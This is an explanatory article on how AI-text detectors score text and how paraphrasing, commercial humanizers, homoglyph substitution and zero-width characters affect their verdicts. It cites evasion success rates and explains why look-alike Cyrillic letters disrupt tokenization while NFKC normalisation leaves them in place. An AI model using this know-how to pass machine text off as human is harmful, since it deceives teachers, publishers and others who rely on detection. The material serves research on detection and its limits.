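# Paraphrasing and homoglyph substitution: how each changes AI-generated text, and whether detectors still catch it

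## How AI-text detectors reach a verdict

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a text was written by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models produce fluent prose one small piece at a time, and readers often cannot tell it from a person's. A detector usually has only the text itself, with no record of who typed it and no access to the model that may have written it.

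Universities use detectors to flag student essays, publishers and conference organisers to vet peer reviews, employers to screen job applications, and platforms to moderate user posts. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) list these uses in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* and add that people who rely on a score often cannot inspect how the program arrived at it. Social scientists also use detectors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied two of them to a sample of 5.1 million web pages and estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

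Writers who want to avoid such a verdict can use authorship obfuscation, which means changing a text to make its author, here a machine, harder to identify while keeping its meaning. Paraphrasing does this by rewording the text. Homoglyph substitution keeps the wording but replaces some letters with characters that look the same but have different codes, such as Cyrillic а for Latin a. Either change can shift a detector's score because of how the detector calculates it.

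### Tokens and perplexity

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads as single units. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example: after the word "President", a model puts 0.37 on "Joe", 0.24 on "Biden" and 0.11 on "Donald", which leaves 0.28 for everything else. To write, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To score a finished text, a detector runs a model over it and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually comes next.

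Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. Take the natural logarithm of each token's probability, average the logarithms, reverse the sign, and raise *e* to the result:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p )

where N is the number of tokens and p the probability of each. The sentence "President Joe Biden said" is short enough to score by hand. The first word has nothing before it, so scoring starts at the second. The probability for "Joe" comes from the example above, and the other two are invented for the illustration.

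| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Joe | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Biden | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| said | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The last column adds up to 2.65, the average is 0.88, and the perplexity is about 2.4. One can read this as the model facing, on average, a choice among 2.4 equally likely tokens at each step. Now replace "said" with "giggled" and suppose the model gives that word a probability of 0.0005. The perplexity jumps to about 18. (In a passage of several hundred tokens a single odd word would barely register.)

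Low perplexity means predictable text, and machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. In one set of measurements, *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) found an average perplexity of about 10.7 for AI text and about 16.5 for human text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) attributes the gap to word choice. A model has learned the writing habits of a whole population and favours statistically likely tokens, whereas a person picks words to fit a meaning, an intention and a situation, and these are often not the likeliest words. The gap also appears when one model measures the perplexity of another's output. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that small, old models such as GPT-2 give lower perplexity to the output of modern models than to human prose, and puts this down to overlap in their training text.

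### Statistical detectors

A statistical detector scores how predictable a text is to a language model, without being trained on labelled examples. The simplest version would flag any text with low perplexity, meaning high predictability. This fails when an unusual prompt makes machine text look unpredictable, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was ordinary machine prose, but its perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text, because "capybara" and "astrophysics" rarely appear in the same sentence. The prompt makes both words predictable, but the detector has only the answer.

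Binoculars, a detector built by Hans and colleagues, corrects for this with two closely related models. It calculates the logarithm of the text's perplexity and divides it by the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable the second model's predictions at each point in the text are according to the first model. The cross-perplexity estimates how improbable each next word would be if a machine were writing. An odd topic raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little. The capybara paragraph had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a Binoculars score of 0.73, so its cross-perplexity was about 3.0. Human text scores around 1 on average, and Binoculars classifies text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written.

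Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar correction with a different calculation. At every position, it compares the log-probability of the actual token with the log-probabilities of the tokens the model might have produced instead. In the "President" example, if the remaining 0.28 of probability is split evenly among 28 other words, a token drawn at random from the distribution has an average log-probability of −2.24, with a standard deviation of 1.52. "Joe", at −0.99, is 0.8 standard deviations above that average, and each of the 28 rarer words is about 1.6 below it. Fast-DetectGPT adds up the differences between the actual and average log-probabilities over the whole passage, then divides by the standard deviation for the passage. Machine text typically scores around 3 and human text around 0.

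The same habit of word choice is easier to see in a longer text, because the differences add up in proportion to the number of tokens, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. If a writer's tokens exceed the average by 0.45 each and the standard deviation per token is 1.5, the score is 3 after 100 tokens and 6 after 400. Bao and colleagues found that the accuracy of Fast-DetectGPT rose steadily with passage length.

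Both methods remain standard points of comparison, and *SPADE* (2026) still tests against them, using newer pairs of models for scoring. They measure whether a model could easily have produced the text, not whether one did. The US Constitution scores 0.76 on Binoculars, well inside the machine range, because models have seen it so often that they can nearly recite it. Plain or formulaic human prose can be misclassified for a similar reason, though the risk is smaller. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a study by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven early detectors judged English-proficiency essays by non-native speakers. The essays that all seven flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Binoculars did much better on this kind of writing, and Hans and colleagues report 99.67% accuracy on essays by learners of English.

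### Trained detectors

A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from labelled human and machine texts. Its developers either fit a classifier to measurable features of style or fine-tune an existing language model, such as RoBERTa, on the labelled examples to separate the two classes. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes this as the most common approach to detecting machine-written essays. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how the company generates a machine-written "mirror" for each human text and trains its commercial detector on the pairs. The company then looks for human texts that the classifier still gets wrong, generates mirrors for those and trains again.

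Such a classifier learns its own cues, and it takes some work to identify them. Dugan and colleagues trained a detector on peer reviews, then used a second network to break its internal activity into features that a person can read. Many turned out to be single words or bits of formatting. The word "thorough" occurred in 79,708 machine-written reviews and 9,606 human ones. A double colon after a bold heading occurred in more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Sentences beginning with "I", however, pointed to a human reviewer.

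These are habits of particular models from 2024, so a detector that has learned them may work poorly on text from other models. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, call such detectors inherently generator-specific. Dugan and colleagues' results support this to a fair degree. With the cut-off set so that 5% of human texts were wrongly flagged, a classifier they had trained on a large mixed collection caught 98.9% of machine texts from that collection but only 53.2% from a separate test set. Binoculars, which was trained on neither, caught 56.0% and 59.9%. The trained classifier therefore did much better than Binoculars only on texts from its training collection. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) calls it the central open question whether any of these classifiers detect stable signs of machine authorship rather than quirks of their training data.

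A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator builds into text as the model generates it. *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) describes a scheme in which each token determines a "green" list, and the model draws the next token from that list more often than it otherwise would. Anyone who knows the rule for choosing the lists can count the green tokens in a text and test whether there are more than chance would produce. This test can only detect text from models whose operators added the watermark.

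### From a score to a verdict

Statistical and trained detectors both output a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which that number becomes a verdict. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that the detector correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates, so a TPR means little without the FPR.

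The usual practice is to fix the false positive rate first. Shill and Nandi (2026) do this for Binoculars in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, using texts from RAID, a 2024 benchmark with eleven generators. They set aside 720 human documents and placed the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. Then they applied the threshold to 720 other human documents and 720 machine documents. It flagged 6 of the human documents (0.8%) and 531 of the machine documents (74%).

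The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on what proportion of the texts it checks are machine-written. Given 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts, a detector with a TPR of 74% at an FPR of 1% flags 740 machine texts and 10 human ones, so nearly 99% of its flags are correct. If the same detector checks 10,000 essays of which only 100 are machine-written, it flags 74 of those and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than half of the writers accused on that basis would be innocent.

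A threshold's FPR may also change when it is applied to a new kind of text. Visokay and colleagues found that the open version of Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu pages but more on .com pages. They estimated error rates separately for different kinds of page and corrected for them, which a teacher checking one essay through a web form cannot do.

### AUROC

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and random guessing gives 0.5. *SV-Detect* (2026) fitted a classifier to only surface cues, such as dashes, curly quotes, formatting and stock phrases, and got AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another.

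A detector can have a high AUROC but a low TPR at a low FPR. For example, if a detector scores 100 machine texts and 100 human texts, every machine text might score higher than 98 of the human texts but lower than the other two. The AUROC is then 0.98, because the machine text scores higher in 98% of machine-human pairs. An FPR of 1% allows only one false positive, so the threshold must be above at least one of the two highest-scoring human texts. That puts it above every machine text too, so the TPR is zero. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many with an FPR too high for a university to accept, so a few high-scoring human texts barely lower it.

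Real detectors show the same effect less starkly. In Shill and Nandi's tests on unaltered text, the trained detector RADAR had a slightly higher AUROC than Binoculars, 0.874 against 0.854, but at 1% FPR it caught only 24% of machine texts while Binoculars caught 74%. On peer reviews written by GPT-4o, Dugan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.957 for Binoculars but a TPR of only 34.5% at 1% FPR. Hans and colleagues argued in 2024 that AUROC alone is inadequate when the harm comes from false accusations, and they reported their own results at an FPR of 0.01%. Others still lead with AUROC, including Macko and Kopal's *CEAID* (2025), which uses it as the primary measure and reports TPR at 5% FPR in an appendix. Figures from different studies are comparable only when they use the same measure and the same FPR.

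An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank human texts as more machine-like than machine-generated ones. In the Fast-DetectGPT paper, a crude baseline that used only the average uncertainty of the model's predictions scored 0.19 on stories by ChatGPT, which means it rated the human story as more machine-like in about 81% of pairings. Because the baseline had found a real difference between the two classes, reversing its scores would have made it a passable detector. Reversing the scores is less useful when obfuscation causes the inversion, since whoever runs the detector would need to know which texts had been altered before deciding how to read the scores.

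## Which methods people use to hide machine authorship

*Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2024) defines authorship obfuscation as masking an author's writing style or signature while preserving the meaning of the text. It counts an attempt as successful when a detector that flagged the original misses the altered version.

### What counts as obfuscation

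The definition requires an existing text and covers both human and machine authors. It is less clear about purpose, because "masking" suggests an intent to hide, while an experiment can only measure whether the author became harder to identify. Several ordinary practices are borderline cases.

Take proofreading. A chemist writes an abstract and asks a chatbot to tidy the English. The wording moves away from hers, but there is no machine author to hide, and the edit may even add traces of one. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, made texts of roughly this kind by asking Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to improve 642 published abstracts. They describe two ways to label the results. Someone testing whether a detector recognises a model's output would label them machine-written. Someone deciding whether the chemist deserves a penalty would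 treat her as the author and the model as a polishing tool. Neither label makes the edit an obfuscation, since nobody is concealing a machine's work. (The prompt asked for at least some changes and for prose that sounded more human-like, so Karr and colleagues place it nearer to light rewriting than to grammar correction.)

Someone who runs a chatbot's essay through a grammar checker may unintentionally lower its detector score. Researchers would count that as obfuscation in an experiment, but a disciplinary panel might not.

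Translating a paper for publication changes far more of its text than proofreading does. If a chemist writes in Portuguese and has a model translate her paper into English, almost none of her original words remain, but she is still the author, and she does it because the journal's readers need English. Round-trip translation takes a text from English into Spanish, for example, and back into English. Researchers class it as a method of obfuscation because the text ends up in its original language with only the wording changed.

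A writer can also ask a model for disguised text from the start. *Fake It ’Til You Make It Human* (Creo, Hormazábal-Lagos and colleagues, 2025) describes four systems entered in a competition to produce text that detectors classify as human. One system had a small language model invent a writer, with a life history, quirks and a writing style, and then write the article as that person. This has the same aim as obfuscation but falls outside the definition, because no existing text is altered. Researchers therefore can't measure what changed by comparing the text with an original, as they can with obfuscation.

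Detectors miss some machine-generated text that nobody has disguised. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue a text, with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. Both kinds continued a single opening sentence. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rated the base models' continuations as far more human. A low AI score on a machine-generated text therefore doesn't prove that anyone altered it.

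People can also use homoglyphs to hide their own writing style. In *Hijacking Text Heritage*, Dilworth (2026) studies this as a way to protect privacy from stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style. From a few anonymous posts, an analyst might estimate the writer's age group or country. Stylometric programs depend heavily on matching characters, so look-alike letters should disrupt them. Dilworth also disguised section headings in the paper this way. A Cyrillic letter in an English sentence may therefore come from a person hiding from an analyst, with no language model involved.

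### What each method acts on

*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's content from its expression. Content is the events, claims and viewpoints in the text and the relations between them. Expression is the word choice, grammar and organisation used to convey them. In one example, a short story, Jane finds a stray puppy in a park, reads its collar tag and takes it home to a grateful owner. A writer could tell the same events in one sentence or in a list of five points with hardly any change to the content. On this account, humanizing an AI text replaces its expression and keeps its content.

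Homoglyphs fit neither half of this scheme, because they change neither the events nor the words.

Macko and colleagues tested ten freely available methods, which they sort into round-trip translation, paraphrasing and text edits. The table divides the text edits further because they are a mixed group.

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Tools tested in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | Wording and sentence structure | Most of the meaning | Two translation models |
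| Paraphrasing | Wording and sentence structure | Most of the meaning, and the language | Pegasus, DIPPER, ChatGPT |
| Synonym replacement | Single words | Sentence structure | One dictionary tool |
| Homoglyph substitution | Character codes | Wording and appearance | Two tools |
| Zero-width characters | Character codes | Wording and appearance | One of the two homoglyph tools |

Zero-width characters add to a text's code but don't show on the page. The two tools missing from the table, ALISON and DFTFooler, make edits designed to mislead a classifier, without querying the detector under test.

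Methods that rewrite whole sentences can accidentally change the meaning. Pegasus and DIPPER are paraphrasing models built for English. When Macko and colleagues ran them on texts in ten other languages, the output was sometimes in a different language from the input. After three people read a sample of the results, the team dropped both models from its later experiments. Homoglyph substitution doesn't carry this risk if the substituted characters look the same as the originals.

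Terms for these methods vary between fields. Dilworth, writing from a privacy perspective, lists four approaches, which are obfuscation, translation, imitation and injection. Obfuscation covers only paraphrasing and synonym replacement. Imitation rewrites an existing text in somebody else's voice, and Dilworth's example is an AI translator that accepts "George Orwell" as a target language. Macko and colleagues would call this paraphrasing, because the text stays in the same language. Injection covers homoglyphs, zero-width characters and deliberate misspellings.

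### Humanizers as a product

A humanizer is a commercial tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors label it human. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) reviewed 19 tools chosen for search popularity and academic relevance. Sixteen were humanizers. The others were DIPPER and two mainstream writing aids, Grammarly and Quillbot, which many people presumably use without trying to hide AI authorship. Masrour, Emi and Spero all work for the detector company Pangram, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

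Vendors aim most humanizers at students, and some at marketers who generate hundreds of blog posts and do not want search engines to recognise them as AI text. At the time of the review, two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store, a catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT, passed the user's text to an outside humanizer.

Some of these products are language models given a short instruction. Masrour and colleagues extracted the instruction from one popular tool, which was to produce a reasonable approximation of the input's full meaning in a conversational tone. Others replace words with synonyms from a dictionary. The dictionary tools follow the original sentence by sentence, while the tools built on language models depart further from it and may add or drop whole sentences.

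Masrour and colleagues sorted 19 humanizing tools into three tiers by how faithful and fluent their output was, regardless of whether it fooled detectors. The eight top-tier tools kept the tone and level of the original. The four in the middle kept the message but wrote worse, and one turned university prose into something a middle-school pupil might write. The seven at the bottom produced broken sentences, rows of question marks and citations to works that do not exist. As a check, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose the more fluent of the original and the humanized version, with 25 samples per tool. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the top tier, 15% for the middle and under 3% for the bottom.

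Humanizers can produce fluent text that gets facts wrong, and such text may not meet the definition's requirement that meaning survives. Public leaderboards now run about a dozen humanizers on the same texts every month. They score closeness of meaning by comparing numerical summaries of the original and the rewrite, a measure that barely registers a changed date or a dropped name. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked such details directly in *Humanized but Still True?*, comparing the numbers, names and quoted passages in the October 2026 outputs of 11 commercial tools with those in the source texts.

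Each tool altered at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because most of the changes were to quoted passages. Nine of the 15 quoted passages were sample phrases, terms or questions that nobody had actually said, so rewording them did not make the text false. Still, ten of the 11 tools altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents. The percentages are rough, since each is based on about 20 documents per tool, and the programs that extracted and compared the details counted some harmless rewordings as changes, such as "twenty years" for "two decades". Even so, commercial rewriting keeps a text's meaning only in the loose sense of keeping its gist.

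Wang and colleagues also tested a humanizer that anyone can download and run, with a built-in prompt to keep every fact, number, name and quotation unchanged. On news and speeches from US federal agencies, it kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. But it reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quoted passages whichever prompt it was given, and most of those were statements by named people.

All three of these teams tested Undetectable AI, a humanizer. Karr and colleagues recorded that its pricing page offers to refund the cost of a rewrite if the result is flagged as not human. In March 2026 its website claimed more than 22 million users. The company also advertises its own detector, which it says is over 99% accurate. Independent tests disagree on whether the tool's output passes as human. Detectors missed nearly all of it in Karr and colleagues' study but rated most of it machine-written in Wang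 and colleagues' audit.

### What people are known to use

A tool's existence is weak evidence of how many people use it, or on what kinds of text. Evidence of use is much scarcer, and nearly all of it concerns students.

The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reports that large technology companies and small start-ups use social media to promote tools that help students trick teachers and detectors. *AI로 과제해도 걸릴 일 없다?* (이, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper, relays a New York Times report that humanizers and "autotypers" are spreading on TikTok and YouTube. An autotyper enters finished text slowly or with typing errors, so that it looks as if a person typed it. This hides machine authorship while leaving the wording mostly unchanged, and it falls outside every family of methods in the table. Karr and colleagues recommend checking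 a student's drafting history before acting on a detector's flag, and autotypers undermine that safeguard.

Web traffic is somewhat more direct evidence of use. Ground News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI*, a news summary from January 2026, reports 33.9 million visits to 43 humanizer sites in one month. It also mentions 150 tools, charging up to $50. However, a visit may not lead to a rewrite, and one person may make dozens of visits. The rewritten text may also be human work. The summary describes students who run their papers through detectors before handing them in and revise whatever gets flagged, because they fear a false accusation. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes a British student who had never used AI for an assignment and still worried constantly about detection. Some humanizer traffic therefore comes from people disguising their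 own writing, but the visit count doesn't show how much.

Surveys measure students' AI use, but the ones cited here don't show how many students who paste in a chatbot's text then disguise it. About two-thirds of American students use AI regularly for schoolwork, according to The Star. In Britain, AI use was near universal among the 1,054 full-time undergraduates in HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), run by a higher-education think tank. The Decoder reports from the same survey that the share of students who put AI-generated text directly into exam papers has quadrupled since 2024. Packback's *Generation AI*, a January 2026 survey of nearly 700 college students by an education-software company, found academic dishonesty at about its historical rate. The last two findings could both be true if students have swapped an older way of cheating for a newer one.

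There is almost no evidence about homoglyphs in submitted work. Masrour and colleagues' notes on 19 tools describe rewording, synonym swaps, simplified sentences and added errors, but none mentions look-alike characters. This is weak evidence that the tools avoid them, because the reviewers judged the output by reading it, and a reader can't tell a good homoglyph from the original character. Homoglyphs are used elsewhere. Dilworth gives the example of phishing, in which criminals register a web address that looks like a bank's but contains a substituted letter. Free software for swapping characters in prose also exists, including one tool named after the detector it was meant to beat. No university, publisher or detector company appears to have published a count of replaced characters in the work it receives.

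The lack of figures on homoglyph substitution is odd, because a program could easily search a million essays for words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters. Paraphrasing is harder to count, since nobody can recover the original draft from a finished essay. Without those figures, the popularity of the two methods has to be inferred from what vendors sell, which strongly suggests that paraphrasing is more common.

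### Why experiments pair paraphrasing with homoglyphs

Researchers give homoglyphs as much attention as paraphrasing, even if people mostly paraphrase in practice. In their study of seven Central European languages, Macko and Kopal chose paraphrasing for its usability and homoglyphs for their effectiveness.

In 2024, Macko and colleagues measured how often each method got a machine text past a detector that had caught the original. They used output from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna, all available in 2023, and left out detectors that performed poorly on unaltered text. Averaged over 11 languages, their homoglyph tool succeeded 57% of the time, while ChatGPT, given a one-line request to paraphrase the text, succeeded 10% of the time. Rewriting has become much more effective since then. Wang and colleagues' study covered 11 humanizers. In October 2026, seven commercial detectors gave the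 output of nine of them an average probability of 0.6 or higher of being human.

Paraphrasing is easier to use than homoglyph substitution. ChatGPT kept to the right language in all 11 cases and needs no special software. It also returns ordinary prose with no odd characters, whereas a check for mixed alphabets immediately exposes homoglyph text.

Cost probably also affects which methods researchers test. Macko and colleagues avoided paid services. Karr and colleagues limited their sample to 642 abstracts because they had to pay for every round of humanizing and scoring. Masrour and colleagues could humanize only as much text as a basic monthly subscription to each tool allowed. A homoglyph script is free to run, and so is an open paraphrasing model on a laboratory's own computers. Macko and Kopal applied both methods to 2,800 texts, half of them human, using a DeepSeek model for the paraphrases.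 Many experiments on "paraphrasing" therefore use a plain request to a general-purpose model, which is a milder treatment than the products students pay for.

Character normalisation, which replaces look-alike and invisible characters with ordinary ones before scoring, can undo a homoglyph attack but has no effect on a paraphrase. How well a detector catches one method is therefore a poor guide to how well it catches the other.

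## What homoglyphs and paraphrasing each change in a text

A computer stores text as a sequence of numeric codes, and a font displays each code as a shape. A homoglyph looks nearly the same as the character it replaces but has a different code, so a reader comparing the altered text with the original will miss it, though they will notice a paraphrase at once. A program that matches words by their codes may score the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the homoglyph version.

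### One letter in one word

Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a code, gives letters from different alphabets separate codes even when they look the same. The Latin a in "Paper" is U+0061, and the Cyrillic а, used in Russian, is U+0430, but most fonts draw them identically. Software that sorts words or reads them aloud needs the separate codes because letters that look the same can stand for different sounds. Cyrillic Р, for example, looks like Latin P but stands for an "r" sound.

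Computers save the codes as bytes. UTF-8, the encoding used by about 98% of websites, takes one to four bytes per character, according to *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a study of how such characters distort language research. A basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter two. The table compares three versions of "Paper" that look alike on the page.

| Version | Characters | Bytes |
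|---|---|---|
| All Latin letters | 5 | 5 |
| Cyrillic а in place of Latin a | 5 | 6 |
| Zero-width joiner after the P | 6 | 8 |

The swap also changes the tokens. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from letter sequences that are common in a large body of text, and "Paper" is common enough to be a single token in many vocabularies. A Cyrillic а hardly ever occurs between Latin letters, so the tokenizer splits the altered word into shorter pieces, such as "P", "а" and "per". A language model gives these pieces low probability because Cyrillic letters rarely follow "P" and "per" rarely follows a Cyrillic letter. One swap therefore replaces a likely token with several unlikely ones, which raises the passage's perplexity. In an example by Creo and Pudasaini, replacing 10% of the characters in a short passage changed 70% of its tokenization.

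Some look-alikes are more convincing than others. Shill and Nandi's table lists 47, nearly all Cyrillic or Greek, that stand in for 34 Latin capitals and small letters. It includes both Cyrillic а and Greek α as substitutes for Latin a, but most readers would notice the Greek letter in an English word. Unicode publishes a much longer list, with 1,861 characters that resemble a basic Latin letter, digit or symbol. Some pairs look alike only in certain fonts, and Di Cristofaro gives the example of the digit 1 and the small letter l in Times New Roman.

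### What stops working

Replacing letters with good homoglyphs doesn't change a text's word order or meaning, and the altered text looks the same in print as the original. The substitution does change the character codes, which causes problems for software that works from them.

An exact search for "Paper" skips the version with the Cyrillic letter, and a word count lists it as a separate word. Di Cristofaro tested three programs that linguists use to count words on a short sentence with two emoji and a word in decorative Unicode letters. A person would count eight items, but one program counted nine and the other two counted 13. He also tested characters without emoji, using a file of 8,160 Latin letters and common symbols, many of them look-alikes. One program, AntConc, listed only 2,000 of them, though its results depend on the settings. He didn't test Cyrillic letters inside English words,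 but the errors would have the same cause. According to Dilworth, though, the plagiarism checker Turnitin appears to find the sources of copied passages even when they contain homoglyphs.

A spell-checker looks words up in a dictionary, so it will probably underline "Pаper" although the word looks correct. A screen reader, which reads text aloud for blind people, also works from the character codes. Depending on the software, it may mispronounce the word or announce the substituted letter by name, which can make a page that looks normal tiring for a blind reader.

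Other programs can return badly corrupted output without any warning. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) ran a program that extracts the verbs from a text, before and after they inserted homoglyphs. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of verbs found in both versions by the number found in either. With 5% of characters replaced, about 15 per text, the overlap was 0.77. With 30% replaced, it fell to 0.30, yet extraction failed outright in only about 5% of cases. Creanga and Dinu describe this as a change to 70% of the verbs, which is too high, because if the two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.30 means that 46% of the verbs in each list still match.

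Language identification can also fail. In 2024, Macko and colleagues ran a standard language identification program on their altered texts, including the output of two homoglyph tools. One tool replaces nine Latin letters with Cyrillic ones and scatters zero-width joiners through the text, and the program assigned 37% of its output to a different language. The other tool only swapped letters, about one in ten, and the figure was under 3%, the same as for methods that hardly changed the text.

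### Zero-width characters

A homoglyph replaces a letter, whereas a zero-width character is added to the text. In Macko and colleagues' tests, the tool that inserted zero-width joiners made texts about 24% longer, while the tool that only swapped letters left their length almost unchanged.

These characters also have ordinary uses. The zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one. For example, it joins a face with crossed-out eyes and a "dizzy" symbol to make the face with spiral eyes. Persian spelling uses a related character, the zero-width non-joiner. Finding one of these characters therefore doesn't show that somebody tampered with the text.

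Zero-width characters are easier to remove than homoglyphs. Unicode classes zero-width characters as format characters, and a program can delete that whole class in one step, as Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *DeBERTa-ConPara*. Doing so also breaks up some emoji. Removing homoglyphs requires a replacement table with an entry for every look-alike.

Unicode has a standard procedure, NFKC, for merging variants of a character. It turns the joined "ﬁ" of some typefaces into f and i, and a raised ⁵ into 5. But it does not convert Cyrillic а to Latin a, because Unicode classifies them as separate letters. Creanga and Dinu confirmed that NFKC did not undo their homoglyphs.

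### How paraphrasing tools differ

Paraphrasing tools differ mainly in how much text they handle at once and how much control the user has. Pegasus, one of three kinds in Macko and colleagues' 2024 comparison, rewrites one sentence at a time. It can replace words and rearrange a clause, but it can't merge two sentences or move a point to another paragraph. It also can't use the surrounding text to work out what a word like "it" refers to.

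DIPPER, which Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues released in 2023, rewrites a whole paragraph. Users can separately set how much the wording changes and how much the order changes, so they can ask for new words in the old order.

A chatbot has no such settings and can only be steered through the prompt. Macko and colleagues gave ChatGPT a one-line request to paraphrase, which left it free to add, cut or reorder text. Three people rated samples of the English output, with 1 as the top mark, and ChatGPT averaged 0.9, Pegasus 0.8 and DIPPER 0.5. The ratings varied widely from text to text, especially for DIPPER. All three systems date from 2023 or earlier, while the DeepSeek model that Macko and Kopal used for paraphrasing dates from 2025.

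A paraphraser's output can also be fed back in for another round. Creanga and Dinu did this three times with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on texts that another model had written. Their prompt asked for more human-sounding prose with more varied sentences. One rewrite replaced "analyze" and "discover" with "examine" and "reveal". They measured verb diversity, the number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs. Despite the prompt, it rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human average of 0.57.

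Length probably accounts for part of that rise. The machine-written originals averaged about 50 verbs and the rewrites about 18, and a short text has less room to repeat a verb. The short rewrites also limit the overlap between the verbs before and after rewriting, which the paper measured at 0.13. Even if every verb in a typical rewrite had come from the original, the overlap could have been no higher than about 0.43. Length doesn't explain everything, though, because Mistral's explanations in the style of a PhD had a verb diversity of 0.95, while its neutral explanations of similar length had 0.82. The experiment covered one small model, and newer ones may behave differently.

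### What a rewrite keeps, loses and adds

A single paraphrase usually preserves a text's topic and main claims. Shill and Nandi compared 2,160 English documents with DIPPER paraphrases of them. They scored closeness of meaning by comparing numerical summaries of the two texts, as the humanizer leaderboards do. The paraphrases averaged 0.87 out of 1, while versions with about a fifth of the words replaced by synonyms scored 0.92.

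They also report that paraphrasing changed 96% of word positions, but this figure overstates the rewriting because a single added or missing word shifts every word after it. Deleting only articles such as "the" changed 82% of positions. The overlap in three-character sequences is a fairer guide, and it was about 0.50 for the paraphrases. Much of the old wording was still there, but in different places.

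Paraphrasing preserves register less reliably. Besides the humanizers that simplified university prose, Masrour and colleagues found some that wrote in an academic tone regardless of the input.

The tool also adds material. Masrour and colleagues' review includes an invented citation, "Westwood, 2013", attached to a sentence about community service. Another essay contained "CGSizeMake", the name of a function in Apple's programming tools, followed by page numbers. Better tools leave subtler traces in the words and constructions they favour. Shill and Nandi found that detectors gave more uniform scores to machine texts after DIPPER had rewritten them, and concluded that a paraphraser replaces the first model's signature with its own.

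### Factual errors in humanized text

A score of 0.87 gives little information about whether particular facts survived. The most direct evidence is an audit by Wang and colleagues, which found altered numbers, names or quoted passages in the output of all 11 commercial humanizers. The audit used 33 texts from a public leaderboard's October 2026 round. Six language models wrote the texts, which included essays, blog posts, marketing copy, business emails and news articles. Each humanizer rewrote all 33, producing 363 rewrites.

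A program listed these details in each source and looked for them in each rewrite. It compared numbers by value, so "$1.9 billion" matched "1,900 million". It counted a person's name as kept if the surname appeared in the rewrite, but any passage of three or more words in quotation marks had to reappear word for word. The program found 94 details in 20 of the 33 sources and none in the rest.

| Kind of detail | In the sources | Altered by the best tool | Altered by the worst tool | Average over 11 tools |
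|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 56 | 2 | 13 | 12% |
| Names | 23 | 0 | 8 | 14% |
| Quoted passages | 15 | 11 | 15 | 90% |

On average, about one number in eight and one name in seven had changed or disappeared. WriteHuman altered 13 numbers and 8 names, while HIX Bypass altered 3 numbers and no names. Quoted passages changed or disappeared most often, though most were only sample phrases.

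The program may miss some alterations and flag others wrongly, and nobody checked its judgments by hand. An AI system that had not seen earlier labels reviewed 20 pairs of texts and agreed with 26 of the 31 alterations the program had flagged. This suggests that about one in six flagged alterations is a false alarm.

The program also misses errors, because it checks only whether a value appears somewhere in the rewrite. In one text, advice to rest two to three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before. The program still counted the 2 as kept, because "a second ride" appeared elsewhere. In another, "30–40%" became "30–50%", and the program found its 40 in "40 miles". These missed errors may be the most serious for a reader who acts on the advice.

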